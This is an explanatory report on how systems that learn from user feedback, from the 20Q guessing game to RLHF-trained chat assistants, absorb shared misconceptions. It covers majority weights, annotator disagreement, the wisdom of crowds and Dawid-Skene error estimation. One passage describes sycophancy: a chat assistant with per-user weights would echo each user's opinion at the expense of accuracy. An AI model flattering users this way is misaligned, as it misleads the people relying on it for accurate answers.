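# Learning from users' answers: how mistaken feedback shapes what a system believes

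## How a program learns from the people who use it

20Q is a computer version of the parlour game Twenty Questions. A player thinks of an object, the program asks about it, and after about twenty answers the program guesses what it is. The Canadian programmer Robin Burgener wrote the first version in 1988. He gave it twenty questions about a cat, and nearly everything it has stored since comes from the people who played it. By 2006, according to Scienceline's *Twenty Questions, Ten Million Synapses* (2006), the program classified rabbits as rodents and dolphins as fish because most players believed they were.

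Both entries are wrong. Dolphins are mammals. Rabbits are lagomorphs, an order they share with hares and pikas, although zoologists classed them as rodents until 1912. Nothing in 20Q could have corrected either mistake, because its players were its only source of information. Many systems in daily use also learn from what their users say, choose or approve, without access to the right answers. Chat assistants trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes are a familiar example. People disagree about what such a system should learn and how far its designers can trust the users, and 20Q is simple enough that a reader can work through the problem with pencil and paper.

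This report uses four terms. The *ground truth* is the correct answer according to the facts or a reliable check, regardless of what anyone thinks. *User feedback* is anything users give that a system learns from, including answers, votes, choices between responses, and reactions in words. A *system's belief* is what the system has stored or is disposed to say, such as a number in a table or the probability of an answer; the term doesn't imply that the system has a mind. *Aggregation* is any rule that combines many answers into one, such as a majority vote or a weighted average. For rabbits in 20Q, the ground truth is "not a rodent", the feedback is a long series of yeses and noes, the belief is a positive number in one cell of a table, and the aggregation rule is little more than addition.

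### Sixty million games

*Reversing The Twenty Questions Game* (2023) mentions a program that played Twenty Questions before Burgener's did. It dealt only with animals and appeared in the 1973 collection *101 BASIC Computer Games*. Burgener's addition was to have people train the program by playing it. According to Kevin Kelly's *20Q* (2005), Burgener gave the program to friends on a floppy disk and let their answers accumulate. Burgener told ToyDirectory, a toy trade publication, that three people were playing it a couple of times a week before he put it on the web in the mid-1990s, and then suddenly a hundred people were playing it every day. By May 2005, according to Kelly, the online version had played 16 million games. Mental Floss' *how electronic 20 questions games work* (2008) put the total above 60 million.

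A later handheld toy stored 2,000 popular objects from the online table on a chip. The toy does not learn, so whatever players had taught the online version by then stayed fixed in it.

Kelly reported that the online version guessed correctly 73% of the time. Scienceline reported 80% after twenty questions and 98% after twenty-five, and Mental Floss traced the same two numbers to the game's own website. For the toy, Kelly's article gave about 80% and ToyDirectory's almost 50%. These figures look more like the maker's estimates and a reviewer's impressions than measurements, though the game does guess right surprisingly often. Burgener told Kelly that the program was still learning but that its share of correct guesses had stopped rising. New kinds of players kept arriving, including people from other cultures and people with little English, and the program was adjusting to them.

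### A table of objects and questions

Burgener (2006), in *Artificial neural network guessing method and game*, a US patent application, describes the mechanism. He calls it a neural network, but it lacks the hidden layers of a modern one and is easiest to picture as a very large table, with objects along one side and questions along the other. Each cell holds a number, the *weight*, which links one object to one question. A positive weight means the answer for that object is "yes", a negative weight means "no", and the size of the number is the strength of the link.

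Players' answers carry weights too. The game accepts "Yes", "No", "Probably", "Doubtful", "Sometimes", "Rarely" and several more. Each answer has a sign, which shows whether the player agrees or disagrees, and a value from 1 to 4, which shows how firmly. "Yes" is worth 4, and "Unknown" is worth nothing.

During a game, the program ranks the objects by comparing each answer with the matching cell for every object. If the answer and the cell have the same sign, the program adds the answer's value to the object's score. If the signs differ, it subtracts that value. In Burgener's example, the player is thinking of a dog, and the remaining candidates are dog, cat and lion. When the player answers "Yes" to "Can it bite?", the program adds 4 to the scores of objects with a positive weight for biting and subtracts 4 from those with a negative weight, and the cat falls behind. A "Yes" to "Can you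 find it on a farm?" then rules out the lion. These score changes are temporary and are used only to rank the candidates.

To choose the next question, the program looks at the leading candidates and counts, for each question, how many have "yes" in the table and how many have "no". It usually picks the question with the smallest difference between the two counts. With six candidates, a question that splits them three and three is ideal, because either answer removes half of them, and a question with the same answer for all six is useless. Occasionally, the program instead picks a question that would confirm the current favourite. If the favourite is a carrot and the other candidates are lettuce and tomato, it looks for the question on which the carrot's weight is furthest from theirs.

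The program learns permanently at the end of the game. Once it has identified the object, it goes back over the questions it asked and changes the cells for that object alone. An answer that agrees with the stored weight strengthens it, usually by the value of the answer, and one that disagrees weakens it. If the cell was empty, the answer fills it. When the program fails to guess, the player can type in the object, and Scienceline reports that the program then attaches the answers to that object in the same way. So a player who thinks of a rabbit and says "Yes" to "Is it a rodent?" moves the program toward classifying rabbits as rodents, probably without knowing it.

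### What a majority does to a weight

The consequences of this rule take only a few lines to work out. Let p be the share of players who answer "yes" to "Is a rabbit a rodent?", and suppose that everyone gives a full yes or no. Burgener does not state how far a disagreeing answer lowers a weight, so assume that the step is 4 in both directions. A game then raises the weight by 4 with probability p and lowers it by 4 with probability 1 − p. The expected change per game is

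4p − 4(1 − p) = 4(2p − 1),

and after n games, starting from zero, the expected weight is

4n(2p − 1).

This is positive when p is above one half and negative when it is below. The formula does not include the ground truth, so given enough games, the sign of the weight matches what the majority believes, whether or not the majority is right.

If n = 1,000 and p = 0.6, the expected weight is 4 × 1,000 × 0.2 = 800. The standard deviation is about 124, so a negative weight is practically impossible.

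Now suppose that a popular nature series teaches people about lagomorphs and p falls to 0.4. Each further game lowers the weight by 0.8 on average, so it takes another 1,000 games to return to zero. Until then, the table still classes rabbits as rodents, although most current players know better. Even if every new answer were correct, removing the 800 points would take 200 games. If the error had built up over 10,000 games, undoing it at p = 0.4 would take another 10,000. The rule counts old and new answers equally, so the longer an error has been accumulating, the longer it takes to reverse.

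Limiting the size of the weight changes this a good deal. Burgener suggests storing each weight in a single byte, with seven bits for the strength and one for the sign, which limits it to values from −127 to 127. At p = 0.6, the weight would reach 127 in about 160 games and stay near it. If p then fell to 0.4, the weight would come back down in only about 160 games, whether the error had built up over a thousand games or a million.

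The cap lets a table lose errors quickly, but it also makes the table lose evidence. On a question where 52% of players say "yes", a capped weight will have the minority's sign about 7% of the time, however many games people play. Without the cap, the chance of this after 10,000 games would be a few in 100,000. Burgener probably did not have any of this in mind. He proposes the byte as an optimisation and allows for more precision, and the made-up weights in his examples run to 5,000 and 9,000, which are too large for a byte. A cell at 5,000 would need 1,250 consecutive "no" answers to reach zero.

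All this applies to cells with many answers, but most cells had few. According to Kelly, the program had accumulated ten million associations after a million online games. At twenty answers a game, that is about two answers for each association. The answers were also spread very unevenly. Burgener told ToyDirectory that about one game in a hundred was about a carrot. For less popular objects, a single player could determine what the program stored. If 60% of players would say "yes" and only one has answered, the weight has a 40% chance of having the minority's sign. After 25 answers, the chance is still around 15%.

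This may be how 20Q got some of its stranger entries. *Uncommon knowledge about a computer game* (2003), a post on the weblog kottke.org, lists what the program displayed after it had correctly guessed "a computer game". According to the list, a computer game probably lays eggs, can swim, is cold-blooded, lives in grasslands and has a handle. Most players are unlikely to have thought so. Several of these entries would fit a reptile, and one possible explanation is that somebody thought of a reptile and then told the program that the object was a computer game.

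### One odd answer and many

20Q is known for coping with wrong answers, and in one sense the reputation is accurate. Scienceline reports on a talk at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center in which Burgener described a player who is thinking of a horse but answers the opening question with "vegetable". By the sixth or seventh question, the program has moved away from vegetables and asks something like "Does it have fur?".

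It can do this because it never permanently rules out an object. Older guessing programs followed a decision tree, so one mistaken answer sent them down the wrong branch with no way back. In 20Q, a mistaken answer lowers the right object's score by a few points, which the other answers can make up. Suppose a player thinking of a horse gives seven full-strength answers, the first of which is mistakenly "vegetable". Ignoring the stored weights, the horse agrees with six of the seven and scores 6 × 4 − 4 = 20. A carrot that agrees with "vegetable" and two other answers scores 3 × 4 − 4 × 4 = −4. In Aether's thread *Are You Ready to Test Your Mind with 20Q?* on Physics Forums, one player thought of a black hole and got some of the answers wrong, but the program still guessed it after sixteen questions.

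20Q filters out mistakes only within a single game, where it can compare each answer with the others and with the stored weights. If most players share an error, the stored weights already contain it, so a player who answers correctly about rabbits looks inconsistent. Tolerating a mistake during a game also doesn't keep it out of the table afterwards. Once the program has correctly guessed "horse", the learning rule uses every answer in that game, including the mistaken "vegetable", to adjust the horse's cells. A slip like that does no lasting harm because few other players repeat it.

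The success rate doesn't reveal shared errors either. Suppose 60% of the people who think of a rabbit call it a rodent. A table that lists rabbits as rodents will agree with 60% of these players, while a table with the zoologist's answer will agree with 40%, so the wrong entry is better for guessing what a player has in mind. An 80% success rate is therefore evidence of how well the table predicts players, but very little evidence of how well it describes animals.

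### Four kinds of wrong answer

Collecting more answers will correct some errors but entrench others, depending on what caused them. Wrong answers have at least four causes: slips, shared misconceptions, different readings of the question, and motives for giving a particular answer.

A slip is an answer that the player would take back after a moment's thought, like "vegetable" for a horse. Slips are mostly *independent errors*, meaning that one player's mistake doesn't make another player's more likely. If everyone knows the truth and 5% of players press the wrong button, the expected weight after 1,000 games is 3,600 instead of 4,000, so the belief is slightly weaker but still correct. Errors of this sort cancel out over many answers, which is the idea behind the mathematical theory of majority votes.

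The same mechanism does harm when players share a misconception. A player who believes a dolphin is a fish hasn't misread or mistyped anything and will give the same answer tomorrow. This is a *shared error*, one that many people make in the same direction. More games only make the weight larger. The program can't detect the error from the pattern of answers, because a 60% majority for a falsehood produces the same numbers as a 60% majority for a truth.

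Sometimes players disagree because they understand the question differently. Burgener told Scienceline that people who are thinking of a person choose "other" over "animal" when the game asks for a category. These players may well know the biology, but in everyday English "animal" often excludes humans. In his patent application, Burgener describes two players who both think of a pig but answer "Can you eat it?" in opposite ways because of their religions. One takes the question to be about what is permitted, while the other perhaps takes it to be about what is possible. His remedy is to keep separate weights for different groups of players. Smaller ambiguities come up constantly. A player in Aether's thread was thinking of a piece of paper and answered "Sometimes" to "Do you use it at night?". The program guessed the object, then reported that answer as a contradiction on the grounds that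 people do not use paper at night.

Such answers are not obviously wrong, and the patent application does not try to decide whether they are. Burgener says near the start that he will use "wrong", "inaccurate", "misleading" and "inconsistent" interchangeably, which is reasonable for a guessing game. But an answer then counts as wrong when it disagrees with the table, which is made of earlier answers. Neither the terminology nor the arithmetic takes account of what is actually true.

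The remaining kind covers people who have a reason, such as mischief, to give an answer they do not believe. Mental Floss considered 20Q hard to "poison" with deliberately wrong answers because so many other people play. That seems right for a carrot, since thousands of honest players also answer questions about it, but it is much less convincing for the thousands of obscure objects with only two answers per cell.

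Politeness can also make users' answers inaccurate. *Mobile Health Interventions* describes an experiment in which Clifford Nass, a researcher on how people respond to computers, and colleagues asked participants to rate a computer that had just tutored them. Participants gave higher ratings when they answered on that same computer than when they answered on a different one in another room or on paper. In interviews afterwards, they denied having been polite to a machine. The finding dates from the 1990s and may not have lasted. *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (2023), whose title refers to the theory that people treat computers as social actors, points out that the original participants knew computers mainly as word processors, so any social behaviour from a machine was new to them. An experiment on old desktops cannot settle whether people are polite to newer and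 more talkative machines.

Money is a third motive. Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* reports on a November 2024 survey of 11,114 American adults. People sign up for such surveys themselves and collect a small reward for each one. The researchers included four questions to which the true answer was almost certainly "no". One respondent in ten claimed to have visited the International Space Station, and 6% said they used a social media platform the researchers had made up. In all, 18% said "yes" to at least one question.

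These errors lean towards "yes", which is worrying for a system that adds up answers. 7% of respondents said "yes" to at least ten out of fifteen unrelated yes/no questions, and the share dropped to 1% once Pew Research Center removed everyone who had fallen for a planted question. People who answered at random would give roughly as many false noes as false yeses. A fairly small group that favours "yes" can reverse a majority. Suppose that 45% of sincere players would say "yes" to some question, and that one player in ten says "yes" to everything. The overall share of yeses becomes 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.45 = 0.505, and the weight ends up with the wrong sign. Money is hardly a motive in 20Q, because nobody earns anything by playing it, but companies do pay many of the people whose judgements go into training language models.

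### From votes to language models

A language model, the kind of program behind a chat assistant, produces text one piece at a time according to probabilities. Developers change those probabilities through training, not by adjusting cells in a table of objects and questions. *Preference training* means adjusting a language model so that it produces more of the responses people prefer. The best-known form is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). In outline, people see two responses to the same request and choose the better one. Since nobody can judge the millions of responses that training requires, developers use these choices to train a second model, the *reward model*, to give higher scores to the responses that people tend to choose. The language model then produces responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. If 60% of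 people prefer the response that calls a rabbit a rodent, a reward model that fits their choices will score that response higher. In the standard formula, the gap between the two scores settles at ln(0.6/0.4), about 0.41. Extra votes make this figure more certain but not larger, whereas the weight in an uncapped 20Q cell would keep growing. But the next stage of training favours whichever response has the higher score, and if developers push it hard enough, a 60% preference can become an answer that the model gives nearly every time. Ground truth affects this process only as far as the people comparing the responses know it and choose accordingly.

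## The view that users' opinions are the right thing to learn

20Q guesses better when it classifies rabbits as rodents, since most players would say the same. On one view, this classification is therefore not an error, because the program learned what it needed for the game and would have played worse if it had followed a zoology textbook.

### A true table and a believed table

Suppose three candidates are left and the program has three questions to separate them. A zoologist's table and the players' table differ in one cell.

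| | Is it a fish? | Does it have fur? | Is it sold in tins? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphin (zoologist's table) | No | No | No |
| Dolphin (players' table) | Yes | No | No |
| Tuna (both tables) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Seal (both tables) | No | Yes | No |

A player who is thinking of a dolphin and believes it is a fish answers the three questions "yes", "no" and "no". Each answer adds 4 points to an animal's score if it matches the table and subtracts 4 if it doesn't. With the players' table, the dolphin scores 12 and the tuna 4. With the zoologist's table, both score 4, so the program has to choose between them at random. A player who knows that dolphins are mammals answers "no" three times. The program then finds the dolphin with the zoologist's table, but with the players' table the dolphin ties with the seal. If 60% of players think dolphins are fish, the program finds the dolphin in 0.6 +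 0.4 × 0.5 = 80% of games with the players' table and 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 70% with the zoologist's.

A table that stores the split does better than either. Suppose the disputed cell records that 60% of players say "yes", and in every other cell players give the expected answer 95% of the time. The answers yes, no, no have a probability of 0.6 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.54 if the object is a dolphin and 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.045 if it is a tuna, so the dolphin is twelve times as likely. After three noes, the dolphin is eight times as likely as the seal. The program guesses "dolphin" for both kinds of player because the table records how opinion divides, not just the majority answer.

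### Separate weights for separate groups

Another way to handle divided opinion is to keep separate weights for different groups of players, as Burgener proposes. The program asks for a player's age, sex and location, then uses and updates only that group's weights. It can also guess the group from the player's answers, the same way it guesses an object, using a second table with groups in place of objects.

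Keeping separate entries for different groups of players suits the question of whether you can eat a pig. Suppose that 70% of players belong to a group in which 95% say "yes", and 30% to a group in which 5% do. A single "yes" in the table matches the answers of 68% of all players, while a separate entry for each group matches 95%. But splitting the table leaves less data for each entry. 20Q had roughly two answers for each association, so ten equal groups would have had one answer for every five entries.

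*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that gives some evidence on how much group membership helps. Systems had to predict how particular annotators, the people who label examples for machine learning, had labelled a text. Seeing an annotator's earlier answers helped the winning system a great deal and demographic details barely helped it, although a team with a smaller model did benefit from nationality and ethnicity. This favours Burgener's second method over his first. But individuals were hard to predict when there were many of them. In a task where 506 people had judged whether online replies were ironic, the winner got 28.9% of individual answers wrong, compared with 31.6% for always giving the most common answer. Every annotator in the test had also appeared in the training data, so the contest provides little evidence about newcomers,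 and a public game has many of them.

A more basic difficulty is that Burgener treats the rabbit and the pig as two examples of players with different perceptions, and offers separate weights for each group as the remedy for both. Two religious groups can both be right about what they may eat. But if one group mostly believes, wrongly, that rabbits are rodents, separate weights give that group a table in which rabbits are rodents. With groups of one person each, the program would return each user's own opinion. In a chat assistant, this would be *sycophancy*, agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement.

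### Disagreement among annotators

Machine learning researchers have made a similar case about annotators. They usually collect a few labels for each example, keep the majority label and treat the rest as noise. Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, argue that "disagreement is not noise but signal". They showed medical sentences to 10 to 15 crowd workers each and asked what relation a sentence expressed between two marked terms, such as "treats" or "causes". They then scored each sentence for clarity by treating the vote counts as a vector and dividing the largest count by the vector's length. For one sentence, all 13 workers chose "symptom", which gives a clarity of 1. Another got four votes for "causes", four for "other" and three for "associated with", which gives 4/√(4² + 4² + 3²), or about 0.62. Researchers can then give unclear sentences less weight when they train and test a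 system.

Medical experts were not clearly better at this than the crowd. One sentence stated only that a physician had been the first to identify the relationship between haemophilia and a joint disease. The experts marked it as "causes" because they knew that haemophilia causes the disease, while the crowd workers read the sentence literally and marked no relation. The task was to record what the sentence expressed, so the experts' knowledge led them to the wrong label, much as a zoologist's knowledge would lead to wrong answers in 20Q.

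Aroyo and Welty go further and call truth "entirely relative" in every field except mathematics, with more of a connection to what people agree on than to anything else. Their own example counts against this, because haemophilia causes the joint disease regardless of how many readers find that claim in the sentence. The experts' mistake was to answer a question about the world when they had been asked about a text.

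Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, takes a more careful position. She prefers "variation" to "disagreement", because "disagreement" suggests that the views can't all hold, and she distinguishes variation from errors such as slips of attention. She accepts a single truth where annotators largely agree, as on the capital of Italy, but rejects it for questions like whether a comment is toxic. Agreement is a convenient but unreliable sign that a question is factual. Players disagree about rabbits, for example, even though there is only one zoological answer. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) uses a better criterion, under which a question is subjective if it has several valid answers, and recognises that people can also disagree about plain facts because some of them are misinformed.

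The argument matters for chat assistants because developers train them on people's preferences. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, Santosh T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) cites an analysis of two preference datasets in which annotators disagreed on over 30% of examples, with pure error accounting for fewer than a quarter of those cases. The major public datasets nevertheless keep only one judgement per example. Some of the disagreement this discards is legitimate difference over how much brevity or warmth should count, which checking could not resolve because there is no correct answer.

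### Learning and scoring a split vote

Suppose that 60% of people say that a rabbit is a rodent, and let q be the probability that a model gives to "rodent". The standard training loss, called cross-entropy, is

L(q) = −0.6 ln q − 0.4 ln(1 − q).

Training lowers this loss, which is smallest where its slope is zero. That happens when 0.6/q = 0.4/(1 − q), or q = 0.6, so the model does best by reproducing the vote. If developers first replace the votes with the majority label, the loss becomes −ln q, which keeps falling as q approaches 1, so training on the same 60/40 split now pushes the model toward certainty. Scored against the actual votes, the loss is 0.67 at q = 0.6 and 1.85 at q = 0.99. An accuracy test would show no difference, because both models answer "rodent".

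Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, prove that training on one randomly drawn vote at a time gives the same loss on average as training on the full distribution of votes. A model that learns from users' answers one by one can therefore learn the distribution without anyone counting the votes first. In their experiment on photographs of everyday objects and animals, models trained on majority labels were 85.7% accurate, and those trained on full distributions were 86.9% accurate. The difference in loss against the human votes was much larger, with 0.728 for majority labels and 0.510 for full distributions.

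Developers can also correct much of the overconfidence after training. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026) studied how severe people judged cyberbullying to be. On one measure, a model trained on majority labels was 0.318 away from the annotators' distribution. Adjusting the trained model's probabilities reduced that distance to 0.233. Training on the annotators' distributions instead did only slightly better, at 0.228.

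Cross-entropy is awkward to interpret because a perfect prediction scores 0.67 on a 60/40 vote but 0 on a unanimous one. Leonardelli and colleagues dropped it from their contest. For yes/no questions, they used the Manhattan distance, which adds up the differences between predicted and actual shares. On the 60/40 vote, a forced answer of "rodent" has a distance of |1 − 0.6| + |0 − 0.4| = 0.8, a prediction of 70/30 has a distance of 0.2, and a perfect prediction has a distance of 0. For ratings on a scale, they used the Wasserstein distance, which also accounts for how far apart the ratings are. If people said 6, predicting a 5 gives a smaller distance than predicting a 1.

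A perfect score on any of these measures means that the model's answers match what people say. On the rabbit question, a model that gave the zoologist's answer with full confidence would be 1.2 away from the vote and score worse than the forced answer "rodent".

### Where opinion is the answer

Sometimes what people say is the ground truth. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, trained language models on 3,362 survey questions to predict how different parts of the population would answer, and cut the gap between predicted and human answers by up to 46%. The opinions people report are what such a model is meant to predict, so there is no further fact behind them for it to get wrong. Much the same is true of taste. If a system is supposed to pick songs that listeners find sad, the listeners' answers determine which songs are correct.

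Questions that depend on word use are a harder case, and whether dolphins are fish may be one of them. The philosopher John Dupré argues in *Are Whales Fish?* that "fish" is an everyday word that matches no coherent group in biology. A shark and a salmon are barely more closely related to each other than either is to a lamprey, and all three count as fish. He concludes that biologists could not have discovered that whales aren't fish. In his view, whales were fish until educated speakers stopped calling them that. In a nineteenth-century New York case about whether a tax on fish oil covered whale oil, the jury decided that whales were fish. If usage decides what counts as a fish, 20Q's millions of answers are fairly good evidence, although Dupré appeals to educated speakers rather than to everyone who plays.

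*Blood Is Thicker Than Water*, an online essay, replies that grouping dolphins with monkeys and horses explains more of what we observe about them. That is true, and it matters when someone draws a conclusion from the label. A player can loosely call a dolphin a fish because it swims in the sea, but would be wrong to infer that it breathes through gills. The defence is also weaker for calling a rabbit a rodent. Dupré treats "mammal" as a scientific term that everyday language has borrowed, so scientists decide what it covers, and the same is probably true of "rodent".

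When people disagree about values, there is usually no check that could replace their judgements, but a system may still have to act on one of them. Xu and colleagues point to courts, which issue one binding ruling and record the dissenting opinions. This seems a sensible model for an assistant that has to answer a moral question. The assistant can take a position and still report that people are divided.

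*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) offers a test of whether a task behaves as if it has one shared truth or several, in which annotators judge one another's labels. If disagreement comes mainly from items that confuse everybody, the task behaves as if it has one. If certain annotators keep accepting each other's labels and rejecting other people's, it behaves as if it has several. But a shared misconception can also produce such a group. Players with the same folk zoology would accept each other's answers about rabbits and dolphins, and the test would probably classify their errors as a perspective.

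### From the guessing game to triage

20Q sometimes presents opinion as fact. At the end of a game it lists the answers that contradict its table, so a player who correctly said that a rabbit is not a rodent could be told that it is. During the game, that table entry was a reasonable prediction of how players would answer, but at the end the program uses it as a claim about rabbits.

This hardly matters in a toy, but Burgener suggested to Scienceline that the method could also do medical triage, the sorting of patients by urgency. A doctor would bring dozens of handheld devices to an emergency and give them to able-bodied people, who would use them to question the injured and the sick. He reasoned that the program can handle mistaken answers, as a trained nurse does.

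This view is right about symptoms. Patients describe them in their own words and often get them wrong, so a triage program should learn what people with a given illness actually say, even where a textbook would put it differently. But the program should learn the diagnosis from tests or from what later happened to the patient. In 20Q the player knows the object and can confirm the guess, whereas a patient generally does not know the illness. If many people having a heart attack believe they have indigestion, and the program learns from the diagnoses they type in, it will come to link the symptoms of a heart attack with indigestion. It would then predict patients' opinions very well, but some patients would die because of the wrong diagnosis.

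### Storing both answers

A defender of learning from opinion can reply that a system could store both opinions and facts. It could record "60% of players say that a rabbit is a rodent" alongside "a rabbit is not a rodent", using the first to guess and the second to inform. This is a good answer, but it requires more than adding a column of data.

The factual column needs its own source, since copying the majority's answers into it would defeat its purpose. Where no reliable check exists, the cell should stay empty. For 20Q, checking ten million associations at one minute each would take one person about 83 years at 2,000 hours a year. In practice, one would check only the cells where a mistake matters or where a reference work already has the answer.

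The system also has to recognise which column a question is about, and language models can be bad at this. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts*, gave ten open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) statements of the form "I believe that X", followed by "Do I believe that X?" The right answer is always "yes". When X was false, the models gave that answer only 48% of the time, averaged over "believe" and three similar phrases, often because they checked whether X was true instead. An instruction not to fact-check raised the figure to 81%, so the models could largely do the task but had been answering the wrong question. The experiment tested one user's stated belief, not the views of a population, and did not include the leading closed models, which may do better. The error was also the reverse of 20Q's, since the models answered a question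 about opinion with fact. Still, one added sentence changed the result by more than thirty points, so a developer who stores both kinds of answer would have to test whether the model reports the right one when users ask in ordinary ways.

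## The view that many answers cancel out each other's errors

A separate column for facts needs a source, and nobody is going to check ten million associations by hand. People who favour aggregation think users can supply most of the facts. They accept that there is a ground truth and that individual users often get it wrong, but argue that users make different mistakes, most of which cancel out when a system combines enough answers. On this view, 20Q's rabbit entry is an unlucky exception in a table that is mostly right.

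### The ox at Plymouth

The best-known example, reported in *Vox Populi* (Galton, 1907), comes from a livestock show in Plymouth. Visitors paid sixpence for a card and wrote down their guess of what a fat ox would weigh after slaughter and dressing. The closest guesses won prizes. Galton, a statistician, borrowed the cards, discarded thirteen that were defective or illegible, and sorted the other 787 guesses from lowest to highest. The middle guess, or median, was 1,207 pounds. The dressed ox weighed 1,198 pounds, so the median was 9 pounds, or 0.8%, too high.

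A century later, Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, went through Galton's worksheets and found copying errors. The corrected median guess was 1,208 pounds, 11 pounds more than the ox's corrected weight of 1,197. The mean guess was exactly 1,197 pounds.

Part of this success is automatic. As *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* (2022) points out, a median always beats about half of the individual guesses, because every guess on the other side of the median from the truth is further off. The Plymouth median did much better. To beat it, a competitor had to guess between 1,186 and 1,208 pounds, and going by Galton's table of percentiles, only about one in nine did.

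The mean did so well because averaging cancels much of the error that guessers don't share. Suppose each guess is the true weight plus a bias *b* that everyone shares and a personal error with standard deviation σ. If the personal errors are independent, averaging n guesses shrinks their combined effect to σ/√n but leaves *b* unchanged. The Plymouth guesses had a standard deviation of about 62 pounds, and 62/√787 is about 2.2, so the mean of a crowd that size with no shared bias would usually be within a few pounds of the true weight, though hitting the exact pound was luck.

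The competitors' knowledge and motivation may explain why their shared bias was so small. Perry-Coste (1907), in *Not a Vox Populi, but a Vox Expertorum*, suspected that the great majority were butchers, farmers and others who judged the weight of cattle for a living. Galton thought the crowd was more mixed, but even so, the competitors had paid to enter and wanted to win, and many knew a lot about oxen. 20Q's players, by contrast, have nothing at stake and no particular knowledge of rabbits.

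### Condorcet's jury theorem

There is no useful middle guess for a yes/no question. The argument there rests on a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published in 1785. Suppose that an odd number n of people vote, that each has the same probability p of being right, and that their errors are independent. The probability that the majority is right is the sum of the probabilities of every outcome with more than half the votes correct:

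P(n) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, for k from (n + 1)/2 to n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k people are right. If p is above one half, this probability rises with n and approaches 1. If p is below one half, it falls towards 0.

| Voters | p = 0.6 | p = 0.51 | p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 51% | 40% |
| 11 | 75% | 53% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 58% | 2% |

At p = 0.6, going from one voter to three raises the chance of a correct verdict from 60% to 64.8%. The two extra voters change the result only if they both disagree with the first. They correct a wrong verdict with probability 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.144 and overturn a right one with probability 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.096, and the difference, 0.048, is the gain. Each further pair of voters is also more likely to correct a wrong verdict than to overturn a right one, but the gain gets smaller each time.

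The theorem applies directly to 20Q's majority-driven weights, but a typical cell has about two answers, so it guarantees very little for most of the table. It also overstates how reliable the busiest cells are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* calls the idea that huge groups are infallible untenable, and defends only the weaker claim that larger groups tend to do better. The weak point is the assumption that people's errors are independent. A secret ballot stops voters from influencing one another, but two strangers who learned the same mistake at school will still both make it.

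### Learning whom to trust

Condorcet's majority rule gives everyone one vote, which ignores useful information if some people know much more than others. Suppose one person is right 90% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time. A majority of the three is right in 79% of cases, so the best person would do better alone. The ideal rule gives each vote a weight of ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the person's chance of being right, because independent evidence multiplies the odds. Here the weights are 2.20, 0.41 and 0.41, so the first person outvotes the other two.

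Using these weights requires knowing how accurate each person is, and with no right answers to hand there seems to be nothing to measure accuracy against. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, found a way round this for patient records, where the recorded answers contain errors and the true one may not be available. *DAiSEE* (2016), a project that used the method to label video clips for boredom, confusion and similar states, breaks it into steps that come to this:

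1. Guess the right answer to each question from everyone's answers, for instance by majority vote.
2. Treat those guesses as true and estimate how often each person is wrong.
3. Work out the answers again, giving more weight to people with low error rates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

The full method keeps a separate error rate for each kind of mistake, since a person may often miss rodents but rarely report one that isn't there. It also assigns probabilities to the possible answers instead of choosing one, so a question whose answer is uncertain counts only partly for or against the people who answered it.

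Suppose that Anna, Ben and Carl each answer 100 yes/no questions, that "yes" and "no" are equally likely to be right, and that each person is as accurate when the right answer is "yes" as when it is "no". The table sorts the questions by who disagreed with the other two and gives the probability that the majority answer is right.

| Who disagreed | Questions | After one round | In the end |
|---|---|---|---|
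| Nobody | 46 | 99% | 99% |
| Anna | 10 | 62% | 24% |
| Ben | 13 | 75% | 88% |
| Carl | 31 | 96% | 98% |

If the majority answer is counted as correct, Anna is right on 90 questions, Ben on 87 and Carl on 69. This overstates Carl's accuracy, because his own vote helped to make the majority. Anna stood alone on ten questions. On any question, the probability that she is wrong and the other two are right is 0.10 × 0.87 × 0.69 = 0.060, and the probability of the reverse is 0.90 × 0.13 × 0.31 = 0.036. When she stands alone, the probability that the majority answer is right is therefore 0.060/0.096, or 62%.

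The next estimates use these probabilities in place of the majority's verdicts, and Carl's estimated accuracy drops to 63%. His agreement with Ben then counts for less, so Anna's lone answers become more probable, and Carl's estimated accuracy drops again. In the fourth round, the probability that the majority is right on those ten questions falls just below 50%. The estimates eventually settle at 95% for Anna, 80% for Ben and 60% for Carl, and the method overturns the majority on all ten. If the estimates are right, it gets about 95 of the 100 questions right, compared with 90 for majority voting. The method converges slowly in this example, and Dawid and Skene described it as "slow but sure".

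It may seem suspicious that agreement alone can reveal accuracy. For three people, there is a short derivation. Let w = 2p − 1, so that w is 1 for someone who is always right and 0 for someone who tosses a coin. If two people's errors are independent, then twice the share of questions on which they agree, minus one, equals the product of their w values. Anna and Ben agree on 77 questions, which gives 0.54. Anna and Carl agree on 59, which gives 0.18, and Ben and Carl agree on 56, which gives 0.12. So for Anna,

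w² = (0.54 × 0.18)/0.12 = 0.81,

which makes w equal to 0.9 and her accuracy 95%. With only two people, the same reasoning would give the product of their w values but not say which of them was better.

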